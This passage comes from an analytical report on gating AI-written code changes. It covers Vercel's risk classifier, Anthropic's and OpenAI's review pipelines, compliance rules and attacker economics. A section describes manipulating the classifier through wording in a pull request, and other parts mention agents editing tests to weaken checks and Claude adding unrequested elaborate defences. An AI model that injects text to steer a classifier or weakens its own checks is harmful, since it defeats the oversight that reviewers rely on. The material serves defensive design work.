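Before starting the experiment, Vercel decided to stop it if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. Setting these limits in advance was good practice, because people are tempted to excuse bad results once a popular system is in use. But the revert limit was too loose to protect low-risk changes. Engineers reverted only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that humans had reviewed, so the rate for unreviewed ones could have risen to 13 times that before reaching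 the limit.

#### Reverts

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that were reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference.

The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. If the unreviewed changes had the same 0.39% revert rate as the reviewed ones, the chance of no reverts in 671 changes would still be 7%. That calculation treats 0.39% as exact, but it comes from only two reverts. If two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 changes, both would be in the reviewed group 19% of the time. The true rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as about 0.6%.

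Authors could still ask for a review, so the assignment was not random either. They probably asked more often when they felt unsure about a change, which would put more of the doubtful changes in the reviewed group. That group could then have had more reverts even if review prevented several faults. A fairer test would have chosen at random which low-risk changes could skip review.

The one rollback that involved an incident came from a change to the code that redirects visitors between pages. The model had correctly labelled the change high-risk, which triggered a human review, but the reviewer approved it.

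#### Speed, and what the old reviews were worth

The median low-risk change merged in 0.5 hours without review and 2.3 hours with it. At the 90th percentile, the gap was 58.3 hours. Across the whole repository, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Some of the difference between reviewed and unreviewed changes may reflect which ones authors chose to send for review.

Engineers now merge more changes in the evening and at weekends because they no longer have to wait for a colleague to be at work. Fewer people are around to notice a fault at those times, so Vercel depends more on its automatic alarms.

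Vercel also argues that mandatory review was worth little because 52% of earlier reviews "produced nothing", meaning that the reviewer approved the change without comment. Those reviewers may still have read the change carefully, and developers may take more care when they expect a colleague to read their work. However, reviewers approved 18% of pull requests without comment in under five minutes, and during the experiment they asked for corrections to only 0.9% of low-risk changes.

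The clearest benefit may have been for risky changes. Reviewers went from reviewing 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have had more time to look, or they may have known from the high-risk label what to look for.

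The company's headline figure is that 58% of all pull requests merge without human review, but in the experiment only 57% of *low-risk* ones did. These figures are hard to reconcile. Both can be right only if nearly every pull request was low-risk or the headline figure covers a different period.

#### A version in which a person still merges

Ona, a company that sells coding agents, lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes but leaves the merge to a person. To qualify, a change must have fewer than 1,000 edited lines and must not affect database migrations, access rules, infrastructure or test settings, monitoring, or the format of messages between programs (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). Engineers cannot classify their own changes, so they are not tempted to call a risky change safe.

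The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Stark gives no revert or incident rates, so the faster approvals may have come with more faults. Ona justified the policy partly by noting that engineers accepted 88% of the AI reviewer's comments, which doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

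### The two ways a classifier can be wrong

A classifier can err by sending a safe change to a person or by letting a dangerous one through. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies the second error as a critical drawback of "fast lanes" for low-risk changes. Vercel tuned its model to err toward human review, because an unnecessary review does less damage than a harmful change.

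How cautious the model should be depends on the costs of unnecessary reviews and missed faults. Suppose an unnecessary review costs $50, including the delay, one in ten dangerous changes contains a fault that would cost $100,000, and a reviewer catches half of these faults. Reviewing a dangerous change is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $5,000 on average. The break-even point is $50 / $5,000, or 1%, so the model should send a change to a person whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. A model that picked the more likely label would use a 50% threshold and let through far too many changes that should be reviewed.

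#### The security changes that get a low-risk label

Vercel's model labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes high-risk. The other 7–8% are labeled low-risk and can merge without a person reading them, unless they touch a protected file or the author asks for a review.

In an illustrative week, a repository gets 400 pull requests, of which 40 affect security or data integrity. The model labels 300 low-risk, including 3 of the 40. Skipping 300 reviews saves 300 × $50 = $15,000. At the values above, failing to review the three dangerous changes also costs 3 × $5,000 = $15,000 on average, so the policy gains nothing. If reviewers catch only one in ten of the costly faults instead of half, the expected loss falls to $3,000 and the policy saves a net $12,000. Whether the model's 92% detection rate is good enough depends partly on how good the human reviewers are.

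The missed changes may be less dangerous than the average security change. Correcting a spelling mistake on a login page, for example, might count as a security change, but the low-risk label would be right. The missed changes could also be more dangerous, because the model is given only the edited lines and defaults to low-risk if it finds no evidence of danger in them. For example, a program might remove a check because another part of the system supposedly performs it. The edit would look like harmless tidying, and only someone who read the other part would learn that it has no such check.

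Research on AI review supports this concern. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each containing a known bug. The models' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the edited lines. The best model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. Results were up to 25.5% worse on two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the edited lines.

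Reverts will not reveal every change wrongly labelled low-risk, because nobody reverts a fault they have not noticed. The team also needs people to check a sample of low-risk changes without seeing the label. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 15 changes a week will include a mistake only about once in seven weeks, so a larger sample of low-risk changes that mention passwords, permissions or deletion is also worth checking.

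### A sample policy

The table shows how a company like the shop in the earlier examples might combine these ideas. Its numbers are starting points and don't come from research.

| Change | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and styling | Tests and AI review | Random audit of 5% |
| Fixed transformation, such as renaming a function | A person approves the transformation and reads 20 of its edits, and tests run on every change | Random audit of 5% |
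| Minor update to a package at version 1.0 or later | Tests and a three-day wait, with no wait for security fixes | Canary release |
| Major update, or a new package | A person approves | Canary release |
| Small agent-written change from a task with a good record | Tests that run the changed lines, AI review and four working hours for objections | Human review within two working days |
| New feature behind a switched-off flag | Tests and AI review | A person approves before anyone turns on the flag |
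| Payments, access rules, personal data and public interfaces | The engineer responsible for that area approves | Canary release, with alerts for broken business rules |
| Data migration or deletion | The engineer responsible approves after a rehearsal on a copy | Old data kept until every program that might need it has run |
| Test settings, existing tests, infrastructure and this policy | A person other than the author approves | Monthly audit |
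| Anything else | A person approves | Normal monitoring |

If a change fits more than one row, the strictest row applies. An agent's small correction to the refund function may come from a task with an excellent record, but the engineer responsible for payments must still approve it because it affects payments. A new feature qualifies for the flag row only if all its edits are behind the flag.

Fixed rules based on file names should run first. An AI classifier can then move a change to a stricter category, but never to a more lenient one, so a classifier that misclassifies a change to the payments code cannot remove the need for approval. Similarly, a change's author should be able to request a review but not waive one.

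The row for test settings and infrastructure protects all the others, because an agent that can edit the tests can weaken the checks on its next change. This protection is often missing. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 43–56% of agents' pull requests that changed both a program and its deployment infrastructure merged without human inspection.

The policy also needs to define "small" as a number of edited lines. A limit of 200, rather than Ona's 1,000, may be safer because Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to detect bugs in larger changes and in those that mixed several kinds of files. Agents could split a large change into small ones to stay under the limit, so the rule should count related pull requests together.

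The company should introduce the policy as Vercel did, by labelling changes silently at first, and then enable one row at a time. Each row also needs its own stopping rule. For example, if engineers normally revert 0.4% of documentation and styling changes, and 300 of these merge automatically each month, the company should expect about 1.2 reverts a month. Five or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100, so if there are five in a month, the row should go back to human approval until someone has found the cause. The row should also go back immediately after a single serious incident.

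## How do Anthropic and OpenAI check code written by their own agents?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own coding agents to build software, but they differ in what they check before a change takes effect. The team behind Claude Code requires every change to pass several automatic checks and adds human approval depending on the risk. A team at OpenAI built a new product with very few required checks and relied on fixing problems quickly. Both accounts come from companies that sell these agents.

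Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang also reports that daily changes to Anthropic's *monorepo*, a single repository that many of its teams share, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has a separate repository, so the monorepo changes do not go through the process described next.

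The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It counts time spent repairing bad code as well as time spent reviewing, so skipping a one-hour review saves no time if somebody later spends an hour on a fix.

### A Claude Code change from start to finish

If an engineer asks Claude to add a display of a user's remaining usage limit, Claude tests the change, compares a screenshot with the design, and has a second agent read the edit before opening a pull request. @IT reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says results are two to three times better when Claude can check its own work, though this is his personal estimate rather than a measurement.

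Opening the pull request starts the required CI, which includes tests on every platform the product supports. Several agents also search for bugs in parallel, using the whole repository and the stated purpose of the change. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only those with enough votes. A separate automatic review looks for security flaws. The change cannot merge until the author has fixed each finding or closed it with a reason, so this check is weaker if an agent can close a correct finding by arguing against it.

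A classifier then reads the change and sets the number of people who must approve it.

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and Claude's standing instructions | One |
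| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the risk level does not require it. The usage display would probably be low-risk if it only added code behind a flag. If it also changed how the program stores prompts, it would need one approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that billing code and CI files always need human review, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

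The merge queue repeats the checks on the latest version of the main branch. After the merge, Anthropic's employees normally get the new behaviour first, behind a flag. Cat Wu says in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that a feature reaches the public only if enough employees use it and keep using it. This tests whether people want the feature, which reviewers cannot learn from reading the code. The public release goes to the "latest" channel and later to "stable", for customers who prefer to wait. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

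The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, humans reviewed everything. The team then dropped human review for particular files once AI review was catching, in Wu's words, "100% of the issues there". That percentage can only include issues that somebody noticed. For the most critical parts of the product, a designated owner still reviews every change by hand.

Anthropic sells a version of its AI reviewer that posts findings but does not approve changes. In March 2026, the company described approval as "still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. In Anthropic's own repositories, the owners can let low-risk changes merge on automatic checks alone. In March 2026, the commercial version cost $15–25 per review and took about 20 minutes on average. That is the price of 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour,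 so for small changes the reviewer saves people's attention more than money.

Anthropic also said that 54% of its pull requests received substantive comments after it introduced the reviewer, up from 16% before. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though some may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Neither figure measures how many faults the reviewer missed.

### Fifty rounds of review in one night

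When AI both writes and reviews code, the cycle of review and correction can continue indefinitely. One internal pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds overnight. Engineers checked when the code the reviewer kept flagging had last changed. About 59% of it had been there at the first review, so the reviewer was mostly finding old bugs a few at a time.

For example, if a change contains ten bugs and each review finds 40% of those that remain, six are left after one round and about two after three, even if no correction adds a new bug.

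Anthropic changed its rules for repeat reviews. Paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and correction rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

A reviewer that found fewer bugs would produce the same improvement, so the team also measures how many known bugs the reviewer catches, using past pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. Engineers who know the code confirm where each bug was, and the reviewer runs on these pull requests every day. The team's written priorities rank catching bugs above reducing the number of rounds. The daily test is a good safeguard, but it cannot measure how well the reviewer catches kinds of bugs that nobody has found yet.

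### What a falling revert share can show

The fall in the share of changes reverted is evidence that moving most of the review to machines did not cause a surge of obviously bad changes, but the number of bad changes that got through may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by 20%, for example from 20 among 1,000 changes (2%) to 24 among 2,000 (1.2%).

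The mix of changes may also have shifted. Suppose a team merges 1,000 ordinary changes in June and reverts 20. In September it again merges 1,000 ordinary changes and reverts 20, but it also merges 1,000 small wording changes and reverts two. The reverted share falls from 2% to 1.1%, a 45% drop, although the ordinary changes are no better.

Engineers can also fix a fault without a revert, by turning off a flag or merging a correction. If a team puts more of its code behind flags, reverts will fall even if the number of faults does not. September's changes had also had less time to be reverted than June's when Anthropic published the figures, unless the team counted reverts over a fixed period after each merge.

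Even if the improvement were real, it would be unclear which check caused it. The team was improving its AI reviewer over these months, and by July it was also using a more capable model, Fable 5, to write code. Separate revert and incident rates for each risk level would be more informative, especially for the low-risk changes that nobody approved.

The team says it has no *circuit breaker*, a rule that would automatically require more approvals if reverts or incidents rose. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. Reverts alone might trigger it too slowly. If 100 low-risk changes merged each day and the revert rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, detecting the rise reliably would take about 4,700 changes, or 47 days of merging, according to the formula used earlier for canaries.

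### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo's main criticism is that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, so the reviewers may share blind spots. Voting helps less in that case. If five reviewers each recognise a real bug 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will recognise it 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. A bug that none of the searching agents finds never reaches a vote at all.

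paddo checked five weeks of personal logs for reviews by another company's model on changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of 51 such reviews, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real, and 29 found a serious one. In one case, a program counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out.

paddo acknowledges that these numbers are rough. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. The most important missing comparison is with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Anthropic's 50-round pull request shows that repeated reviews by one model can keep finding old bugs. Still, about a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong and Claude could filter them out, so trying a second model on risky changes seems worth the modest cost.

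### Other repositories at Anthropic

Anthropic uses different policies in different places. Its monorepo receives 30,000 changes a day, or about one every three seconds. If the checks took ten minutes, about 200 other changes would merge while one was being tested. A merge queue that locks the whole repository cannot work at that rate, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, which summarises another of Anthropic's posts. The company therefore concentrates on automatic tests that run after merging and before deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts.

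A team of seven built Scion, the version-control system that now handles this volume, in five months. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*, the team still reviews every change, but they examine what it is meant to do and no longer read every line. They rated Claude better than themselves at writing code, but often had to tell it "no" because it would break a basic constraint of the system or build elaborate defences against unlikely problems.

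In another large project, people approved every change. In August 2026, engineers used Claude to make the claude.ai website and desktop app about three times faster, merging more than 3,000 changes in two weeks. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports the team's statement that none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. The engineers put risky changes behind feature flags and released the riskiest to employees first.

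The sprint shows that human approval can keep up with a high volume of changes, at least for two weeks. But speed improvements are easier to check than most product changes because they have a clearer test. Claude counted the processor instructions that a piece of code used, and CI then rejected any change that raised the count.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers began building a product with the coding agent Codex and decided that no person would write any of its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months, the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team, which had grown to seven, estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though no second team built the product by hand for comparison.

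An engineer describes a task, and OpenAI's Codex makes the change, reviews it and asks other agents to review it. It keeps revising until all the agent reviewers approve. People may review pull requests but do not have to, and agents often merge their own.

Codex can also test each change by starting a separate copy of the product, using it through a browser and reading its logs. When it fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the corrected product.

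The repository has few checks that block a merge. If a test seems flaky, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. But automatic rules enforce some of what a reviewer normally would. For example, custom linters and tests control which parts of the program may depend on which others, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix a violation.

#### Why the team preferred to correct later

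Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The reported output was a million lines across 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. At a reading speed of 400 lines an hour, each engineer would need nearly six hours a day to review that output, which helps explain the claim about waiting.

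Lopopolo adds that the same approach would be irresponsible at low throughput. When there are few changes, waiting delays little other work, people have time to read the changes, and a faulty one may stay in the code for days before anyone works on it again.

Some corrections still take a lot of work despite the high throughput. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so a poor decision spreads. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their preferences into the repository as rules, such as using shared code instead of writing a new version of the same function. Codex now searches regularly for violations and opens small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute, after which they merge automatically.

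Lopopolo does not know whether the design of a fully agent-written product will stay coherent over several years, and warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and rules. The account gives no revert or incident rates, so the harm caused by faults that got through is unknown.

#### A hundred and fifty changes at once

The programmer Steve Yegge runs about 40 agents on an online game, and they produce around 175 changes a day. The build takes half an hour, so a queue that tested one change at a time would get through only 48 a day. Yegge now merges 120 to 150 changes together and sends agents to repair whatever breaks. If 2% of the changes were faulty, a batch of 150 would contain at least one fault about 95% of the time, so the main version would nearly always be broken after a merge.

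Danjou, in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, agrees that testing changes one by one is impossible at this rate but objects that Yegge's method makes repairs take more work. By the time a test fails, the agents that wrote the changes have finished, so the agents making repairs must work out what each change was for. Danjou sells merge queues. The article proposes an improved queue that would send a failure back to the agent that caused it, but this queue does not exist yet.

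The objection still holds, because a fix is easy only if the agent making it knows what the code should do. Saving each agent's instructions with its change would solve part of the problem. The Claude Code team reduces it by starting repairs before the merge. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes an agent that handles test failures, reviewers' comments and merge conflicts while the pull request is still open.

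#### Different stakes

OpenAI's product was an internal beta with hundreds of users among the company's staff and some outside testers, while Claude Code is a public product. If a fault wastes ten minutes of each user's time, 300 users lose 50 hours in total and a million users lose about 167,000 hours, however quickly an agent then fixes it.

Some faults in Claude Code could also be hard to correct. The program runs on customers' computers, where a serious mistake could delete their files. A faulty automatic updater might be unable to install its own fix, just as many computers could not automatically install the fix for CrowdStrike's faulty update. Anthropic has good reason to require a person to approve changes to the updater, however fast its agents work.

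The two policies therefore conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's experiment reasonably supports having few checks before code changes take effect when users are few, known and tolerant of faults, but it doesn't support removing those checks from a product like Claude Code.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole codebase?

Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team thinks nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand part of it asks Claude, which takes a few minutes and gives an explanation of the current code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) presents this as a claim practitioners are now testing.

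The claim is partly uncontroversial, because few people have ever understood every part of a large program. But *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, distinguishes between getting by without a full understanding most of the time and never needing one. Anthropic's figures might support the weaker claim, but four months of reverts are weak evidence about the stronger one.

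*11 posts tagged “cognitive-debt”* (Willison, 2026) collects several developers' accounts of what happens when they no longer understand their code. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher, coached a student team that by the seventh or eighth week could not make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Willison has had similar trouble with projects whose AI-written code he had not read.

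The developer Mario Zechner argues that human slowness used to limit the damage from coding mistakes, since one person can add only so many in a day. He recommends that teams write the overall design by hand and generate only as much code as they can review. Willison agrees about the danger but doubts that writing by hand is the best remedy.

In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. Strategize Your Career's *Is AI making you a worse developer?* reports that the AI group scored 50% on a comprehension quiz and the others 67%, with the AI group weakest on debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial shows that people learn less when AI does more of the work. It did not test whether a team that can always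 ask Claude for an explanation maintains its product any worse.

Such explanations may not reveal some faults, even with a better model. Claude could correctly explain that the shop's refund function refuses customers on day 30, but only someone who knew the policy, or an agent that could read it, would recognise this as a fault. OpenAI's team tries to address this by keeping design decisions and plans in the repository, because Codex cannot use what people remember or discuss elsewhere. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

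Written records help only with decisions somebody thought to write down, so each critical part of a product still needs a person who knows what it is supposed to do. Anthropic's practice here is more cautious than its claim, since designated owners still review changes to the core of Claude Code by hand.

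## When do regulation or deliberate attack require a check first?

The cost comparison assumes that an organisation can choose its own controls and that faults are accidental. Regulators, auditors and customers can remove that choice by requiring approval before release. Attackers cause faults deliberately and look for whatever the checks miss.

### What the main rules require

Requirements vary across five sets of rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) is the US law on the accounts of listed companies. SOC 2 is an audit report that software companies show to business customers. Auditors base it on the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard, and its wording on software is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025). Supply-chain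 Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which includes *Source*, is a voluntary framework that helps protect software from tampering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software in medical devices.

| Rules | Must a person approve each change? | Must approval come first? |
|---|---|---|
| SOX | The Act does not require it, but auditors often look for it | The Act sets no order, but auditors usually expect approval before deployment |
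| SOC 2 | No, the company designs its own approval process | Normally, with a separate process for emergencies |
| PCI DSS | An "authorized party" must approve, but code review can be automatic | Yes, before release to production |
| SLSA Source Level 4 | Yes, two people must agree, unless the owners exempt a bot | Yes, before merging |
| FDA device rules | The manufacturer must approve, and its specialist staff must take part in design reviews | Yes, before the manufacturer implements the change |

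SOX requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The Act contains nothing about code review. The rule that developers must not approve or deploy their own changes to accounting software comes from the frameworks companies use for the assessment. The usual one is COSO, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria*. COSO calls for separating incompatible duties, or for alternative controls where separation is impractical. Auditors accept a combination of *preventive* controls, which stop an error, and *detective* controls, which find it afterwards.

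The SOC 2 criteria require a company to authorise, test, approve and document its changes. They do not define which controls the company must have, according to Linford & Company's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* explains that the criteria come with "points of focus", which help a company judge whether its controls are well designed. One point of focus is a process for approving changes before implementing them.

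PCI DSS is more specific and requires a company to review its custom software for security weaknesses before releasing it. The review can be manual, automatic or both. A manual review involves at least three people: the author, a reviewer who knows secure coding, and a manager who approves the release. An automatic review avoids that rule, but the company must still test every production change and document its approval by "authorized parties". These requirements don't specify that an authorised party must be human, but a company should ask its assessor before relying on this gap.

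PCI requires code to be reviewed before its release to production, so a company that merges on Monday and deploys on Thursday can review the code in between. Deploying the code behind a switched-off feature flag probably doesn't extend the deadline, because the code is already in production.

The same review would be too late under SLSA's Level 4, which requires two "trusted persons" (defined as humans) to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch such as the main version. Both must also approve any edits the author makes during review. An engineer who submits a change can count as one of the two, but a change submitted by an agent needs two human reviewers. The owners can exempt a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot, provided that no single person can influence its identity or code. An AI reviewer fits this definition awkwardly because, even if its code is well protected, its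 verdict depends partly on text that the change's author wrote.

FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. A manufacturer must review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it, and validate it where appropriate. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer usually also needs FDA's permission. FDA can also authorise a plan for specified future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without asking again. Meta similarly vets a codemod once and then accepts its edits.

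### Is Vercel right about compliance?

Phamous and colleagues, who include Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance, argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". This is true of SOC 2, the framework they name. Approving a class of changes in advance is also an established practice. A template from WithPCI, an unofficial guide to PCI DSS, lets routine low-risk changes follow a pre-approved procedure, while a board must approve larger ones.

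The claim does not hold for all compliance frameworks. SLSA's Level 4 requires review by people, and PCI DSS requires a reviewer other than the author whenever a company relies on manual review. Vercel's risk label alone would not count as a PCI code review, because that review has to look for vulnerabilities and the label records only how dangerous the change could be.

Separation of duties is harder for automatic approval to satisfy. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. An engineer who can edit the classifier's instructions could in effect do both, so someone else has to approve any change to the classifier.

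Phamous and colleagues also argue that the classifier improves Vercel's records, because every pull request now has a written explanation of its risk. An auditor can use that explanation to see why the model classified a change as low-risk, but it is much weaker evidence that the change was correct.

Meta is more cautious with code covered by SOX, which RADAR excludes from automatic approval whether a bot or an engineer wrote it. Adams and colleagues explain that exclusions of this kind protect areas where human judgement is necessary. SOX doesn't require human review of every change, so Meta is stricter than it has to be. The choice is still sensible, because financial code is probably a small part of Meta's codebase and reviewing it by hand adds little work. To include it, Meta would have to convince its outside auditor that a new kind of control works, and as a listed company, it must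 publicly disclose any material weakness in these controls.

Some rules don't make clear whether an AI counts as a reviewer. In May 2026, a bot gave a formal "Reviewed-by" statement on a change to the Linux kernel. One developer objected on the Linux kernel mailing list (2026) that only a human could make such a statement. Another asked which rule required this, and knew only of a policy on contributions made by AI.

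### Emergency changes

Reviewing a change afterwards can make sense in an emergency, and the SOC 2 criteria suggest a separate process for urgent changes. Many companies let an engineer deploy an emergency fix at once and require someone to approve it on the next working day. The late approval creates a record, and the reviewer may find a mistake.

Other rules are less flexible. The PCI DSS requirements on code review and approval contain no exception for emergencies, so a company needs a way to approve urgent changes quickly before they take effect. Under SLSA, owners who switch off two-party review to merge an urgent fix break the continuity of that control. Approving the fix afterwards does not restore continuity, and the owners can claim the control again only from a later version. The FDA generally does not need to review an update in advance if it only strengthens a device's cybersecurity,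 but the manufacturer must still check the update before releasing it.

A short check is often worth making even during an outage. In the earlier example of an outage costing $1,000 an hour, a five-minute check by a second engineer adds about $83 in downtime costs. Suppose a hurried fix has a 5% chance of containing a $10,000 mistake, and the second engineer would catch half of these mistakes. The check then prevents an average of $250 in losses. A full review can follow the next day.

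The second engineer may be asleep when a change needs approval. Amazon Web Services' guidance on AI agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends a time limit on approval requests, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default may be to proceed if the fix turns off a faulty feature, but it is to wait if the fix deletes data.

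A company should also count its emergency changes. If their share rises from 1% to 10%, the normal process is probably too slow and engineers are avoiding it. Attackers would also want to avoid the normal process, so the emergency route should never skip identity checks or logging.

### Why an attacker changes the calculation

Honest mistakes happen regardless of which checks a company runs, but an attacker can study the checks and choose a change they are likely to miss. Suppose a company's checks catch 95% of faults in nine areas of its code and only 20% in the tenth. If mistakes are equally common in all ten areas, the checks catch 87.5% of them. An attacker who knows about the weak area can target it and face only a 20% chance of being caught. A catch rate measured on past mistakes can therefore greatly overstate the protection against an attack.

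An attacker can also try again. If a gate stops 90% of harmful changes and a rejection has no consequences, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore reject a suspicious change and also suspend the account that submitted it.

The chance of an attack is hard to estimate because it depends on the controls in place. A company that has reviewed every change for ten years without an attack cannot conclude that attacks would stay rare if it stopped reviewing them.

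Timing matters even more, because malicious code can copy customers' data as soon as it runs, and a reviewer who reads it two days later finds the theft already complete. In the earlier formula, all the harm then happens at once, so a better audit does not reduce the value of a gate. If one change in 100,000 is an attack that would cost $50 million, and the gate stops half of such attacks, the gate is worth $250 per change. For code where an attack could cost only $10,000, the same gate is worth 5 cents per change.

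The check has to happen before the code first runs with access to anything valuable, which may be before the merge. Continuous integration (CI) runs a proposed change to test it, so machines that test outsiders' changes should not hold production passwords.

A later review also cannot retrieve a secret that has been copied, and even deleting it from the repository's history is difficult. SLSA lets owners delete content from a project's history for legal or privacy reasons, but copies may survive in backups and on developers' machines. In Git, the most widely used version-control system, the deletion also changes the identifier of every later version built on the deleted one, so other products that refer to those versions may no longer find them.

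An attacker may also alter the records that an audit needs. From Level 2 upwards, SLSA requires tamper-resistant evidence, created when each change is made, of who made it and which controls applied. A company should keep this evidence where the people and agents who write its code cannot edit it.

A second approver stops a dishonest employee, or someone using a stolen account, from making a change alone. This protection fails if the two people are accomplices, or if the second approves the change without reading it.

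### Protecting an AI classifier from manipulation

A policy that relies on a language model gives an attacker another target. The model reads the change and its description, both written by the author, so a carefully worded submission may influence the verdict. Wording does not affect a fixed rule that protects certain files.

Vercel limits what a deceived model could do. Its classifier has no tools, so it cannot run code, open files or contact other systems. It can return only two risk levels, which lead either to approving the pull request or to posting a warning. If the model fails or returns anything else, the pull request waits for a person. Phamous and colleagues call this "fail-open", but security engineers normally use that term for the less safe opposite, a system that lets things through when it breaks.

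Vercel also makes the model harder to deceive. It removes hidden characters from the text before the model reads it and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors. Each time Vercel deploys the system, the classifier must correctly handle three kinds of test attack.

Passing three tests is weak evidence of protection against attacks that nobody at Vercel has thought of. Phamous and colleagues acknowledge that no single defence stops every attack, and cite research in which attacks got past 12 published defences 71–100% of the time. Protected files and limited permissions are more dependable because they still work when the model is wrong.

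The stated worst case is that one low-risk pull request gets approved automatically. This understates the danger, because a successful attack would make the model label a dangerous change low-risk. The change would still have to come from a trusted author, edit fewer than 100 files and avoid the protected files. Someone using a stolen employee account could easily meet the first two conditions, so the list of protected files has to cover any code that could expose data or credentials.

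### The Linux kernel's retrospective audit

In 2021, Linux kernel developers had to re-examine years of accepted changes because they no longer trusted the contributors. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed changes under false names to study whether reviewers would notice. When more poor-quality changes arrived from the university in April 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment. He asked the community to stop accepting the university's changes and began reviewing all its earlier ones.

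Review before merging stopped the deliberate faults in the University of Minnesota study. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) describes four changes that the researchers submitted. Maintainers found that three were wrong. The fourth was also meant to be faulty, but the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, so the change was correct and maintainers accepted it. Three catches are too few to show that the process is reliable, since reviewers who missed half of all such changes would still catch three in a row one time in eight.

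The audit of earlier work covered 435 changes.

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
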